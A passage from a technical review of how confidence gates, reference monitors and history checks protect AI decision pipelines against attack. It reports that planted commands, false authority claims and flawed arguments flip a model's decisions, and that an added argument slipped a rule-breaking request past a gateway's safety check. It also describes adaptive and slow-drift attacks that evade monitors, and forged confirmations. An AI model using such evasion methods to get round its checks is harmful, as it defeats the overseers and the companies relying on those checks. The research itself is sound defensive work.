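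| Synonyms | 9.1% | 78.6% | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| Paraphrase | 8.0% | 85.8% | 0.5% | 0.4% |
| Irrelevant background | 67.4% | 41.5% | 56.3% | 23.4% |
| Someone's opinion about the answer | 57.5% | 37.2% | 41.0% | 15.3% |
| Flawed argument | 77.2% | 33.3% | 81.6% | 27.2% |
| Command to override the task | 92.0% | 42.1% | 98.1% | 41.3% |
| False claim of authority | 86.1% | 32.1% | 95.7% | 30.7% |
| Command inside an option | 21.1% | 44.8% | 1.8% | 0.8% |
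| Reordered options | 2.4% | 95.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Reordered evidence | 72.0% | 58.3% | 78.6% | 45.8% |
| Near-miss options | 8.3% | 71.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| All | 46.3% | 58.7% | 23.5% | 13.8% |

The figures for reordered evidence come from only 25 questions, so they are much less certain than the others.

Flawed arguments may be harder to defend against than commands. A filter can look for text that gives the model instructions, but a bad argument for paying a claim resembles the ordinary content of a claim. When the researchers removed the few arguments that matched a filter for commands, the rest still flipped 77.6% of decisions. On one support question, Jev gave the correct answer with a confidence of 1.00. After the attacker added a flawed argument, it gave a wrong answer with a confidence of 0.96 to 0.97, high enough to pass a threshold of 0.95.

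The researchers also tested Agentgateway, a program that passes users' requests to language models. Its Jev check rates each request from 0 to 3 for three kinds of danger and rejects it if any rating reaches 2. A request designed to make a model ignore its rules scored 2.5, and the gateway blocked it all three times. With an added argument, the request scored below 1.9 each time and was allowed through. The researchers had developed that argument against a different question, so an attacker may not need to know the exact question a service uses. However, they tried several versions and reported the one that worked.

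### Wrong actions and lost automation

The gate results cover only questions with options or ratings that Jev had answered correctly with at least 0.8 confidence before the attack. When the researchers repeated these questions unchanged, 99.4% of the answers passed the gate again and none were wrong.

Under attack, coverage fell to 58.7% and selective risk rose to 23.5%. Out of 1,000 attacked requests, the service would therefore carry out 587 and send 413 to reviewers. About 138 of the automated decisions would be wrong.

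Raising the threshold to 0.99 reduced selective risk to 7.9%, but coverage fell to 37.7%. Of 1,000 attacked requests, about 30 would end in a wrong action and 623 would go to reviewers. The two sets of figures are not directly comparable, since the second covers only questions Jev had originally answered with at least 0.99 confidence. Even so, 7.9% is more than three times the 2.4% error rate the company can tolerate when a wrong payment costs $500.

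How much this matters depends on how many requests are attacks. Suppose invoices behave like the benchmark's questions and Jev makes no mistakes on honest ones. At a threshold of 0.8, selective risk across all invoices reaches 2.4% when about 16% of them are attacks. Beyond that point, sending every invoice to a clerk costs less than using the gate. If attackers use only the command to override the task, the limit falls to attacks making up about 6% of invoices.

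Replacing words with synonyms led to a wrong automated action in only 0.7% of cases, but it created extra work by pushing 21.4% of previously confident decisions below the threshold. This work was a side effect of searching for edits that made Jev answer wrongly. An attacker who only wanted to lower Jev's confidence might create more of it.

### Confident errors and lost confidence

The researchers also tested the edits they had found against Jev on eight open models. The table includes Jev for comparison and orders the models by their rate of wrong automated actions.

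| Model | Correct decisions flipped | Still automated at 0.8 | Wrong among those | Wrong automated actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decider-4B | 51.0% | 78.5% | 42.5% | 33.3% |
| jevhome-ettin-1b | 51.7% | 67.2% | 35.7% | 24.0% |
| Open-Jev-9B | 45.5% | 72.2% | 28.5% | 20.6% |
| StartLux 4B-Instant | 39.4% | 70.7% | 25.3% | 17.9% |
| Jev | 46.3% | 58.7% | 23.5% | 13.8% |
| CLM | 34.5% | 77.6% | 8.1% | 6.3% |
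| jevhome-E | 34.0% | 54.5% | 9.1% | 5.0% |
| Von | 42.1% | 49.8% | 8.8% | 4.4% |
| Kev-4B | 41.7% | 51.0% | 4.8% | 2.5% |

The share of decisions flipped by an attack is a poor guide to how many wrong decisions pass the confidence threshold. The attacks flipped slightly more of Kev-4B's decisions than of StartLux's, but StartLux produced about seven times as many wrong actions. Kev-4B's confidence tends to fall under attack, so its errors usually go to a reviewer, while StartLux's confidence more often stays high when it is wrong.

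Kev-4B would send reviewers 490 of every 1,000 attacked requests, compared with 293 for StartLux. With a gain of $2 per correct automatic action and a cost of $10 per review, StartLux is better only if a wrong action costs less than about $13. For all but very small payments, a model whose confidence falls under attack is therefore preferable, provided there are enough reviewers and they catch the errors.

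CLM is the only model that meets both of the benchmark's example limits, at most 10% wrong actions and at least 60% automation. But its accuracy without an attack is just 51.3%. The gate figures leave out questions that a model already gets wrong without an attack, so they make an inaccurate model look safer than it is in use.

*JevBreak*, which covered seven models, also found that a confidence threshold does not reliably screen out attacks and that the attacks' success rate varied widely across models.

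### Why calibration does not carry over

A calibrated model learns how strongly each piece of evidence predicts the correct answer in ordinary cases, but an attacker can supply the same evidence in cases where it has no bearing on the answer.

Suppose 80% of a company's invoices are sound, so the odds that an invoice is sound are 4 to 1. A note explaining a price difference appears on 60% of the sound invoices and 6% of the bad ones. The note is ten times as common on sound invoices, so a calibrated model raises the odds to 40 to 1, or a probability of about 0.976. That is accurate for ordinary traffic. Once fraudsters learn to add the note to every bad invoice, the true odds for an invoice with a note fall to 2.4 to 1, or a probability of about 0.71. The model still outputs 0.976, so these invoices pass a threshold of 0.95 although 29% of them are bad.

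Repeated attempts make a confidence threshold easier to defeat. If only one edit in 50 produces a confident error, calibration measured on ordinary inputs may barely reveal it. An attacker who tries 24 independent edits has a 38% chance of finding at least one that works, and 100 attempts raise the chance to 87%. The attacker can improve these odds by using the returned probabilities to guide the search.

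Further calibration training does not necessarily help. *JevAdvBench* compared two versions of an open model, decider-2b, that differ only in a stage of reinforcement learning designed to improve calibration. The attacks flipped 45.7% of decisions in both versions, and the rates of wrong automated actions were 21.9% and 22.0%. In a second pair, the later version had added reasoning as well as reinforcement learning, and it was more likely to follow planted commands. None of this training used attacked examples, so the comparisons do not show whether training on attacks would help.

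Calibration can also fail without an attacker. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) found that when noisier text lowered a model's accuracy by a few points, a fixed threshold no longer ensured the promised accuracy. The same happened when conditions changed over time in a way that made the model worse, and none of the retraining methods in the study fixed this. *Typed Decision Models* (2026), a review of early evidence, notes that Jev's wrong answers in one test of tool use had an average confidence of 0.778. It also concludes that confidence is much less informative on adversarial inputs.

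### Limits of the JevAdvBench results

The adaptive search ran only against Jev 1.13. The other models received edits found by that search, so their results are lower bounds, and a search against Kev-4B might find high-confidence errors. The comparison shows that models can respond differently to the same edits, but not which model is safest.

Jev also supplied 586 of the 862 reference answers, all of which it gave consistently over ten runs, while people reviewed or settled 185. If one of Jev's original answers was wrong, an edit that led it to the right answer would count as a successful attack. Three language-model agents checked the answers without seeing Jev's and disagreed with 7 of the 591 that originally came from it. Five of the 7 were wrong, and the researchers corrected them. This suggests that few wrong labels remain, although the agents could share some of Jev's mistakes. Using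 Jev's answers as the standard also makes its accuracy without an attack, 92.9%, hard to compare with that of other models.

Language models also judged whether each edit left the correct answer unchanged. In a sample of 52 edits that another language model had labelled case by case, the first review matched 75% of those labels. Counting every edit the reviewers rejected as a failed attack lowers the headline share of flipped decisions from 46.3% to 32.3%, which is still far above the noise floor.

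The overall rate of 13.8% wrong actions is an average over twelve kinds of edit, several of which hardly work. A real attacker would use only the effective ones. For 91.5% of the questions that Jev had answered correctly, at least one kind of edit flipped the decision. But the search had access to the correct answer and the exact question, and it could query the model freely. Hiding the questions and limiting repeated submissions would make the search harder, though the Agentgateway result suggests that some edits would still transfer. The study did not test defences against flawed arguments.

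### What a gate is still good for

A confidence gate is still useful for ordinary errors and for uncertainty that no attacker caused, such as that from a blurred scan or an ambiguous message. *Laya as a Typed Probabilistic Assessor* (2026) tested another typed decision model on ordinary inputs. A threshold of 0.70 kept 67.2% of decisions automatic, and 86.0% of those were correct. Escalating the least confident decisions worked clearly better than escalating the same share at random. If reviewers decided every escalated case correctly, overall accuracy would reach 90.6%.

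Even here, the gate missed its target: 14% of the automated decisions were wrong, instead of 10%. The researchers had used the same 1,000 decisions to calibrate the scores and to choose the threshold, which made the threshold look better than it was. Some errors also had very high confidence. In the most confident error on security incidents, the model rated the severity as 3 instead of 4, with a calibrated confidence of 1.0.

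A gate can also catch attacks that nobody has adapted to the model. Tech Trenches reports an engineer's test of Jev on 1,105 cases from InjecAgent, a published set of attacks on software agents. With a threshold of 0.90, the gate covered 41.1% of the cases (about 454) and made no errors, so the true error rate for cases of this kind is probably below 0.7%. But these attacks were fixed in advance, whereas the search in *JevAdvBench* more than tripled the success rate of its first proposals by responding to Jev's answers.

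Whether the gate improves decisions also depends on who handles the escalated cases. *Benchmarking System One decision models against trained classifiers and language models* (2026) proves that a model followed by a second stage is more accurate than the second stage alone only if the model does better on the decisions it keeps than the second stage would. This is because both arrangements treat the escalated decisions identically. On the attacked requests, Jev was right on 76.5% of the answers that passed the 0.8 gate. A clerk who would get more than 76.5% of those cases right would make fewer mistakes by deciding everything, though at a higher cost. *Typed Decision Models* notes that escalating to a stronger model helps little if it makes the same mistakes as the first.

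*Confidence Is Not a Promise* advises companies to calibrate on items that resemble their real traffic, including its noise, and to keep auditing the decisions the gate accepts. Where they can afford the reviews, they should also check regularly that the threshold still holds. These audits can detect a gradual loss of accuracy, but a threshold that held last month may still fail on the first invoice written to get past it.

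## Hard checks on evidence the attacker cannot write

A confidence threshold is weak under attack because the model reads material the attacker wrote. A hard check can avoid this weakness by ignoring the model's confidence and comparing the proposed action with evidence the attacker cannot change.

### The reference monitor

The usual design for such a check is a reference monitor, an idea that *Tether* (2026) credits to Anderson in 1972. This small program runs outside the model, checks every action before it takes effect, and blocks any that its rules do not allow. The rules are deterministic, so a persuasive document may change what the model proposes but not how the monitor applies them.

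*Causality Laundering* (2026) gives the classical requirements for a reference monitor: every action must pass through it, the model must not be able to alter it, and people must be able to analyse and test it. *From Evidence to Effect* (2026) cites Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper for the first requirement, known as complete mediation. In an invoice pipeline, the model would propose payments, but only the monitor could send them to the bank. If another program also holds the bank password, an attacker who reaches that program can bypass the monitor.

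Much recent work concerns software agents, which are language models that operate other programs. *AgentBouncer* (2026) intercepts an agent's requests to the operating system before they run, so a refused operation never takes effect. *Tether* instead runs each command in a temporary copy of the file system and makes the changes permanent only if its policy permits everything the agent has done so far. *Kairos* (2026) monitors all of an agent's input and output, because checking only tool requests would miss any actions the agent doesn't declare.

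Fixed rules seldom cover every case. When a request falls outside *AgentBouncer*'s prepared profile, a language model decides whether it is necessary and safe. The system reuses that decision for the rest of the run and can extend a permission for one file to its whole parent folder. This saves time, but one wrong approval may cover many files. *Kairos* argues that a monitor limited to yes-or-no decisions must either refuse some legitimate work or let some attacks through, because it can only approximate where data came from and cannot have a complete account of the user's intent in advance.

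### A veto is only as sound as the data it reads

Suppose a monitor allows payments only to accounts listed in the company's supplier directory. If an attacker has added their own account to the directory, the monitor will apply its rule correctly and still approve a payment to the attacker. *Agenra* (2026), which presents a language for writing such rules, describes this failure with a compromised address directory. It also notes that a monitor cannot enforce a requirement missing from the policy.

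Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Multi-Source Integrity for Structured Agent Actions*, work out what evidence each part of a payment needs if an attacker may have corrupted some of the sources. Several independent sources must agree on who the payee is. The amount must not exceed the purchase order amount plus a tolerance. The bank account must match the payee's name at the bank and also appear on a list the company made when it took on the supplier.

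The account has to be checked against that list because it often appears only on the invoice. If the attacker may have corrupted the invoice, no rule that reads only the invoice can distinguish a genuine account from a false one, because the company would see the same document in either case. Pandey and colleagues prove that a safe check must refuse to act on such a value unless it can compare the value with a source outside the attacker's reach, which they call a trusted anchor.

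When a value has several sources, the check counts how many separate parties an attacker would have to compromise. Among 450 packages from npm, a public library of JavaScript code, 16% appeared to have three independent records of where their code came from. But two of the three records were held on GitHub, so an attacker who compromised one repository could falsify both. After correction for this, no package had three independent sources. In a database of 70,966 sanctioned people and organisations, about three quarters of the entries came from a single authority. A company that requires independent confirmation will therefore often be unable to get it.

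The method worked well in a simulated payment task that had enough sources. One of five documents contained planted instructions, and four of the five language models tested followed them every time. An agent that trusted those four models made the fraudulent payment in 72 to 100% of attacks. The check allowed no wrong payments with any model, and it refused at most 3.8% of payments when no document had been tampered with. There were only 54 attacks per model, so the true failure rate for a given model could still be about 5%. The attacks on live models also did not adapt to the check.

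### When a check gives no answer

If a check times out, crashes or returns something the pipeline can't interpret, the pipeline should not treat this as approval. In the *Causality Laundering* design, a request goes ahead only if all four layers of the monitor return a pass, so a layer that returns nothing blocks the request. Pandey and colleagues make some sources mandatory for the same reason. When they removed that rule, an attacker could get a payment approved based on a single source.

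Letting invoices through during a short outage of the bank's account check can be reasonable if the timeouts are random, but not if an attacker can cause them. Suppose 10 of 1,000 invoices are bad and the check times out on a random 1% of them. About 1% of the affected invoices are then bad, which is below the 2.4% at which escalation becomes worthwhile if a wrong payment costs $500. But if a fraudster can make the check time out on his own invoices, the affected invoices include all 10 bad ones and about 10 sound ones. Half are then bad, and paying them loses about $249 each on average.

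The pipeline can retry the check a fixed number of times and then hold the invoice for a clerk. An attacker can still create work for the clerk by causing failures, but the money stays in the account. When waiting is dangerous, as with a machine close to failure, blocking the action does not make the system safe, so the case has to go to a person promptly.

The action can also time out after the check approves it, so nobody knows whether it happened. *Agenra* still counts such an attempt against the agent's quota. For payments, this would stop an agent that never received a receipt from sending the same money again and again.

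### Monitors that check privilege and origin

Two designs from 2025, Progent and CaMeL, apply reference monitors to language-model agents. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) controls which tools an agent may use and with what arguments. For example, a rule might allow messages only to one named colleague. Rules that forbid an action override rules that allow it, and the monitor blocks any request that matches no rule.

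A language model writes Progent's first set of rules from the user's request, before the agent reads any outside material, and proposes changes as the agent works. A solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly, checks whether each change would permit anything new. Changes that only remove permissions take effect immediately, while the rest need approval. On AgentDojo, a set of tests in which planted instructions try to misdirect an agent, Progent reduced successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0%. The approver in this test accepted every request for more permissions, so the improvement did not depend on careful approval. The first set of rules alone reduced the rate to 2.5%.

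According to *ConfGuard*, the maintenance monitor, CaMeL takes the plan from the user's request and runs it in a restricted interpreter that records where each value came from. CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks under these restrictions.

Neither design can detect an incorrect value if both the value and its source are permitted. Shi and colleagues say that Progent cannot stop attacks that stay within the permissions a task needs. For example, an agent allowed to pay supplier invoices may be allowed to pay a false one. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) adds that Progent's guarantees depend heavily on whether its rules are correct and complete. *Standing, Not Truth* (2026) explains that tracking origins does not help when the authoritative source contains false data, because the recorded origin is still accurate. The restrictions can also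 block useful work. When Pandey and colleagues added a check modelled on CaMeL's logic to their payment task, no payments went through, fraudulent or legitimate, because the deciding values all came from outside documents.

### Testing a prediction against the machine's own history

*ConfGuard* adds a check that a value is physically plausible. In the maintenance system it protects, a prediction model uses sensor readings to estimate how many operating cycles a machine has left before failure. A language model then reads the estimate and the relevant manual, and orders maintenance, an inspection or nothing. An attacker might plant text in the manuals or make small changes to the sensor readings.

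The first step puts an interval around each prediction. The researchers measured the model's prediction errors on engines set aside for this, and chose a margin that should cover at least 90% of such errors. For their main set of simulated jet engines, the margin was 27.89 cycles, so a prediction of 70 cycles has an interval of 42.1 to 97.9. Planted text can't move this interval, because the prediction model never reads the manuals. Altered sensor readings can move it, and the 90% guarantee then no longer holds.

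*ConfGuard* therefore also compares each prediction with earlier ones for the same machine. The data cap remaining life at 125 cycles, and below that cap it falls by one with each cycle of use. If the model predicted 80 remaining cycles ten cycles ago, it should now predict about 70. *ConfGuard* adjusts the last 30 accepted predictions to the current cycle and calculates two medians. The first, *a*, treats every prediction as if it had been counting down. The second, *b*, leaves predictions near the cap unchanged, since a healthy machine may stay there for some time. Below the cap, *a* and *b* are the same.

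Let *f* now be the new prediction and *w* the margin of 27.89 cycles. The score is the largest of

0, *w* − *f*, *a* − *f* and *f* − *b*.

The term *w* − *f* is positive when the interval extends below zero, which is impossible for a real remaining life. The term *a* − *f* measures how much too fast the predicted life has fallen, and *f* − *b* measures how far it has risen when it should not have. If the score exceeds a tolerance, *ConfGuard* sends the case to a human planner and leaves the prediction out of the machine's history.

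A simpler check would only test whether the interval fits within a fixed physical range. It can catch impossibly low predictions, but it misses an attack that makes a failing machine look healthy, because a long remaining life is possible for a machine of that type. *ConfGuard* calls this attack suppression, and it is the most costly because nobody repairs the machine before it breaks.

### Calibrating on whole histories

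If the tolerance is too tight, planners receive too many false alarms and may switch the monitor off. If it is set so that 5% of scores from healthy operation exceed it, the monitor raises more false alarms than intended, because *ConfGuard* leaves rejected predictions out of the history. After one rejection, it compares the next prediction with older data, which makes another rejection more likely. With a history of five predictions, a tolerance meant to escalate 5% of clean readings escalated 14.0%.

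The researchers instead ran the whole monitor on complete histories of machines that nobody had attacked. Let *m* be the number of histories, *ρ* the target, and *Lᵢ* the share of readings in history *i* that the monitor escalates. They chose the smallest tolerance for which

(*L*₁ + … + *L*ₘ + 1) / (*m* + 1) ≤ *ρ*.

Because a wider tolerance can occasionally cause more escalations, each *Lᵢ* is the highest share at that tolerance or any wider one. The 1 added to the numerator accounts for the next machine, which might be the worst possible case.

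For a target of 5%, the formula requires at least 19 histories. With exactly 19, the monitor must not escalate any of their readings, since 1/20 is already 5%. With 50, it may escalate up to 3.1% of the readings per history on average. If the calibration histories are representative of the machines in use, these limits keep the expected share of escalated readings on a new, unattacked machine at or below 5%. The 5% limit applies to the average across machines, and some machines will exceed it. In the test, the monitor escalated 2.7% of all clean readings, but for one engine in ten the share was 7.6% or higher.

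With fewer than 19 histories, no finite tolerance satisfies the formula, so the procedure sets it to infinity and the monitor never stops anything. This also happened when the researchers set a target of 1%, which requires 99 histories, but had only 50 for each calibration. An operator trying to reduce false alarms could therefore turn off the protection without noticing, since a monitor that never stops anything also produces no false alarms. The software should not start if it has too little data to calibrate.

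### Comparing the order with the evidence

After the language model proposes an order, a second check, the validator, compares the order's urgency with the urgency that a fixed rule derives from the interval. The rule calls for no action if the whole interval is above 60 cycles, immediate maintenance if the whole interval is below 25, and an inspection otherwise.

If the interval for remaining life is 42.1 to 97.9 cycles, the rule calls for an inspection, because the lower end is not above 60 and the upper end is not below 25. A false service notice might still lead the language model to order an immediate replacement while accurately giving the remaining life as 70 cycles. A check on that number would pass, because 70 is within the interval, but the validator rejects the order because the urgency is wrong. The language model then gets one more attempt with a restricted set of actions, and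 if that fails, a human planner decides.

However, the experiments can't have used exactly this rule for immediate maintenance. With a margin of 27.89 cycles, the upper end of the interval can be below 25 only if the predicted life is negative. The reported results make sense if the software ordered maintenance when the lower end was below 25, and one of the paper's calculations uses that version. Both versions of the rule lead to an inspection in the example.

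### How far an attacker can move a prediction

Without triggering the history test, an attacker can lower a prediction by at most (*f* − *a*) plus the tolerance, or raise it by at most (*b* − *f*) plus the tolerance. A single attack must therefore leave the prediction within the tolerance of what the machine's own history implies.

The tolerance in the main test is about 20 cycles, so for the machine with 70 cycles left, the attacker can produce any prediction from about 50 to 90. At 50, the interval starts at 22.1, which leads to unnecessary maintenance if the software uses the lower end. At 90, it starts at 62.1, and the machine gets no inspection. The bound therefore doesn't protect this machine's decision. But if the history implies 110 cycles, the attacker can't get the prediction below about 90, and the decision remains no action. If it implies 20, the prediction can't exceed about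 40, and the decision remains immediate maintenance. A single attack can change the decision only for machines in between. For those machines, an unnecessary repair costs far less than a breakdown.

The researchers calculated how often a single undetected attack could cause harm, using all 10,196 readings from 100 simulated engines. They assumed an attacker who knows the tolerance and can shift a prediction by up to 65 cycles. With the fixed physical range, this attacker could cause false alarms on 52.9% of readings from healthy engines and suppress maintenance on 15.1% of readings from failing ones. With the history test, these figures fell to 4.6% and zero.

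The table compares the history test with other defences and counts false alarms on readings from healthy engines. The fixed attack adds the same disturbance every time, while the adaptive attack is designed to stay below each defence's threshold.

| Defence | Clean readings escalated | False alarms, fixed attack | False alarms, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 70.2% | – |
| Training the prediction model on attacked readings | – | 3.7% | 48.5% |
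| Escalating when the model is uncertain | 5.0% | 23.5% | 92.5% |
| Statistical outlier detector | 1.9% | 0.0% | 50.4% |
| Test against the machine's own history | 2.7% | 0.6% | 4.6% |

The outlier detector did best against the fixed attack, so a test with only that attack would have favoured it. The detector measures how unusual the sensor readings are, whereas the history test limits the prediction itself. Readings that look ordinary can still produce a badly wrong prediction, and undetected adaptive attacks moved the prediction by a median of 54.1 cycles.

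Protection was also better than with the fixed range on other data, but less complete. On simulated engines with six operating conditions, an attacker could still suppress maintenance on 9.9% of readings from failing engines, down from 80.8%. On data from a real compressed-air unit in the Porto metro, the figure fell from 50.0% to 18.3%. The metro data covered only two breakdowns, far short of the 19 histories required. The monitor also escalated 7.5% of the clean metro readings.

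### Why one attack fails completely and another gets worse

The researchers then put the checks around a complete agent and ran 300 attacked cases for each type of attack. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded. Every row uses the same prompt, which gives the language model the rule for urgency. The last column is for planted text that leaves the urgency alone but changes details such as part numbers or technicians' qualifications.

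| Checks in use | Planted text, urgency | Altered sensors | Planted text, other details |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29% | 54% | 18% |
| Check on where values came from | 29% | 54% | 0% |
| History test only | 26% | 8% | 16% |
| Validator only | 0% | 88% | 18% |
| History test and validator | 0% | 12% | 16% |
| All three | 0% | 12% | 0% |

The zeros for attacks on urgency follow from the definitions. *ConfGuard* counts such an attack as successful if the urgency of the final order differs from what the rule derives from the interval, and the validator rejects exactly those orders. The experiment could only reveal faults in the software, such as letting through an order it could not interpret. None of the 8,400 answers had that problem. The zero is therefore valuable as a property of the design, but the fall from 29% to 0% does not measure how well the check resists clever text.

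The validator made sensor attacks worse because it relied on an interval that the attacker had altered, through the sensor readings, to require immediate maintenance in every attacked case. Without the validator, the language model broke the rule in 102 of the 300 cases and ordered an inspection, which happened to be safe. The validator rejected these inspections, and on the second attempt the model ordered the maintenance that the attacker wanted. A strict check on corrupted evidence can do more harm than no check, because it blocks mistakes that would have prevented the harm.

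The second attempt is useful when there is no attack. The language model failed to follow the rule on 41% of clean cases, and without a second attempt the full system would have sent 46% of clean cases to planners. With it, the system sent 8%, all because of the history test. This is higher than the 2.7% reported earlier because these cases came from machines that had already begun to wear out. A company could keep the second attempt for most machines and drop it for those close to failure, where an attacker who raises the prediction gains most from a model that follows the rule, but the researchers did not test this.

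The check on where values came from stopped every attack on part numbers and similar details, but it had no effect on either attack on urgency. The two types of monitor cover different failures, so it makes sense to use them together. The combination escalated 24% of the cases in which planted text had targeted part numbers and similar details.

### Slow drift

The history test relies on the machine's earlier predictions being sound, but an attacker who controls the sensors for long enough can alter those predictions too. Each altered prediction that the monitor accepts becomes part of the history, so the next one can be altered a little more.

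Against an attacker who did this at every reading, the history test allowed false alarms on 63.8% of readings from healthy engines, compared with 100% for the fixed range. The history test did not escalate any of the attacked engines before the first harmful order. Shorter histories were worse, at 86.8% with five predictions, because the attacker can replace them sooner. The calculation assumes the attacker fully controls the prediction within the range that altered sensor readings could produce, so a real attack would probably achieve less.

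A tighter tolerance makes the attack succeed less often but doesn't prevent it. With five predictions, raising the target escalation rate for clean decisions from 5% to 20% lowered the attacker's success rate from 86.8% to 77.5%. It also raised the average cost of escalations from $1.33 to $7.44 per clean decision.

Comparing predictions with something the attacker can't gradually change helps more. When the researchers updated the reference only at an inspection every 25 cycles, the attacker's success rate fell to 48.0%, with no increase in false stops. With an inspection every 50 cycles, it was 65.5%, slightly higher than with the rolling history, because by then the reference no longer described the machine's current state.

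Nor does the history test protect availability, since an attacker can deliberately trigger it, as the forced-abstention test mentioned earlier showed.

### Forged confirmations

A simple, fixed rule that reads the attacker's text can be even easier to fool than a language model. Fujiyama and Shamim (2026), in *Forgeable Confirmation in Automated Computer Security Testing*, studied a pipeline that looks for security holes in web services. After a model assesses a possible hole, a fixed rule decides whether to mark it as confirmed. Teams may use that mark to decide which reports to handle first or whether to release software, so someone who can forge it can waste their time or delay the release.

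The attacker in the study can write the response that the web service returns. Fujiyama and Shamim expect the attacker to be able to forge a confirmation if the rule's decision depends on this response and the attacker can know the value that decides it. Rules that look for certain words in the response meet both conditions, but a rule that waits for a message to arrive at the tester's own server, or separately reads back what the service has stored, does not.

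The researchers forged nine of the pipeline's 15 confirmation rules. They then examined 16 other rules and recorded which ones they expected to be forgeable before attacking them. All 16 predictions matched the final results, with 12 rules forged and four resisting. However, the researchers had allowed the attacker to insert a line break after one early prediction failed. Without that change, 13 of the 16 predictions were right, so the final score somewhat overstates how accurate the original predictions were.

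The fixed rule was predictable and easy to inspect, but an attacker could satisfy it with very little text. Half of its eventual failures had appeared once the attacker controlled 2% of the response, or about six characters. For eight language models doing the same job, the median for reaching that point was 50% of the response. Rewriting the rule did not solve the problem. Four of six versions ignored ordinary sentences, but a single added data field fooled two of those four in 80% of cases, and the other two wrongly confirmed a hole in 66% and 79% of unaltered responses.

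The researchers' remedy accepts a confirmation if any rule that the attacker can't reach supports it, or if at least two reachable rules do. In 1,932 attacked cases without a real hole, forged confirmations fell from 97% to 0%. But the pipeline also confirmed only seven of 39 observed findings (18%), down from all 39. Most of the others had support from only one reachable rule.

Fujiyama and Shamim attribute the improvement to moving the deciding evidence out of the attacker's reach, but their detailed results support this less clearly. The rules that rely on unreachable evidence confirmed none of the 39 findings on their own, so all seven confirmations came from pairs of reachable rules. Requiring two reachable rules was also enough to stop every tested attack. By the study's own reasoning, an attacker who forged two such confirmations at once should succeed. The 0% result therefore shows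 that the combined policy stopped the tested attacks, but only the unreachable rules give a reason to expect resistance to new ones.

Adding a third verdict, escalation, recovers the lost findings by sending a case to an analyst when a rule supports a finding but the policy can't confirm it. The pipeline then missed none of the 39 findings, though analysts had to review 32 of them. It escalated none of 27 clean cases but 97% of the attacked ones, so an attacker who could no longer forge a confirmation could still create work for analysts.

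The evidence is narrow. About 84% of the cases came from one application, and the 39 findings counted as real only because the pipeline's own forgeable rules had confirmed them. Shamim works for the company that develops the pipeline. Further support comes from an automated test of 10,925 rules in a public collection of scanner templates. The test forged 10,325 of them and none of the 585 it had classed as unreachable, but those 585 resisted by definition because the simulated attacker couldn't write the data they read.

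Whether an attacker can write the evidence depends on who the attacker is. If the scanned computer is hostile, it receives the secret values and the address of the tester's server as part of the test, and can send back the expected message. Under that assumption, the attacker could write the evidence for every one of the public rules. Invoice checks have the same limitation. Phoning the supplier on a number already on file can expose an outsider who has changed the bank account on an invoice, but it doesn't help if the supplier is billing for chairs that never arrived.

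## Stopping a process already under way

Phoning the supplier can reveal that a bank account is false, but the payment may already have gone to the bank. Stopping it then has its own drawbacks, which usually grow as the process advances. Pilots face a similar, well-documented problem during take-off.

### The take-off decision speed

As an airliner accelerates along the runway, it needs more distance to stop and has less runway left. Before each take-off, the crew works out a decision speed called V1. They must begin any stop by V1 to stay on the runway. Above V1, they normally continue the take-off, even with a failed engine, and deal with the problem in the air.

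*Takeoff Safety*, the US Federal Aviation Administration's pilot guide, estimates that crews rejected about 143,000 of 430 million jet take-offs through 2003. Crews began over 75% of these stops at 80 knots or less, and these almost never ended in an accident. They began about 2% (some 2,900) above 120 knots. Most of the 97 recorded overruns came from these high-speed stops, so as many as one in 30 of them ended in an overrun. In 55% of the overruns, the crew had started to stop above V1, the maximum speed for beginning a rejected take-off.

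Some of these crews would have been safer continuing. In one accident, the copilot's side window opened four knots above V1. The crew rejected the take-off, and the aircraft hit a blast fence and caught fire. The FAA judges that the aircraft could have continued in about 52% of the overruns. It found virtually no commercial flights in which the crew chose to continue and the aircraft could not fly.

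Crews therefore need a stronger reason to stop as the aircraft speeds up. ICAO's *Takeoff Safety*, a set of training slides, lists eight reasons to stop at low speed, including unusual noise and a burst tyre. For high speed, it lists only engine failure or fire, and an aircraft that is unsafe or unable to fly. An aircraft that cannot fly is also the exception to the V1 rule, because continuing would be worse than running off the runway. OPSGROUP's *Rejected take-offs aren’t new* cites a 2017 accident involving an MD-83 airliner as a case where stopping above V1 was right.

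Waiting for clearer evidence can use up the time in which stopping is safe. In another overrun, the crew decided to stop four to eight seconds after the first vibration, when the aircraft had just passed V1.

### When an abort is worth its cost

A company should abort a process when the expected harm of continuing exceeds the expected harm of stopping now. Let *p* be the probability that a payment is fraudulent, *H* the loss if it goes through, *v* the share of that loss a stop would still prevent, and *K* the cost of stopping. Continuing costs *pH* on average, while stopping costs *K* + *p*(1 − *v*)*H*. The company should therefore stop if

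*p* > *K* / (*vH*).

The table applies this to an $8,000 payment, with made-up costs for each step. The first row matches the cost threshold for a single decision.

| Step reached | Cost of stopping | Loss a stop still prevents | Probability of fraud that justifies stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| The payment is in the company's batch | $10 | 100% | 0.125% |
| The bank has the batch but has not moved the money | $50 | 90% | 0.7% |
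| The money is in the other account | $100 | 25% | 5% |
| The fraudster has withdrawn the money | $100 | 0% | None |

If the company thinks there is a 2% chance of fraud, it should stop the payment while the bank still holds the batch. Once the money has moved, a 2% chance no longer justifies the cost of trying to recover it. Waiting for more evidence makes sense only if that evidence could change the decision and is likely to arrive before stopping becomes much more expensive.

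### The commit point in databases

Database designers choose the last moment a transaction can stop. Suppose a payment has to change both the company's ledger and a separate database of supplier accounts. If only one records the payment, the two will not match.

Two-phase commit prevents this. A program called the coordinator first asks each database to prepare. Each database checks that it can make the change, saves what it needs to finish after a crash, locks the affected records and votes yes or no. If both vote yes, the coordinator writes "commit" in its permanent log, which marks the commit point, and then tells them to finish.

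A single no vote cancels the transaction, so each database has a veto until it votes. Once a database votes yes, it can no longer abort on its own, but the transaction can still fail before the commit point, for example if the other database votes no. After the commit point, the transaction can't be aborted, and a database that crashes has to complete the change when it restarts.

If the coordinator fails after the ledger has voted yes, the ledger may get stuck. It can't safely abort, because the coordinator may have recorded a commit and sent it to the other database, and it can't safely commit, because the other database may have voted no. The ledger can query the other database, which helps if that database has the result or hasn't voted yet. If it has also voted yes and received no result, both must keep their records locked until the coordinator recovers. Failing open or failing closed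 could leave the databases in disagreement, so neither solves the problem.

### Compensating for completed steps

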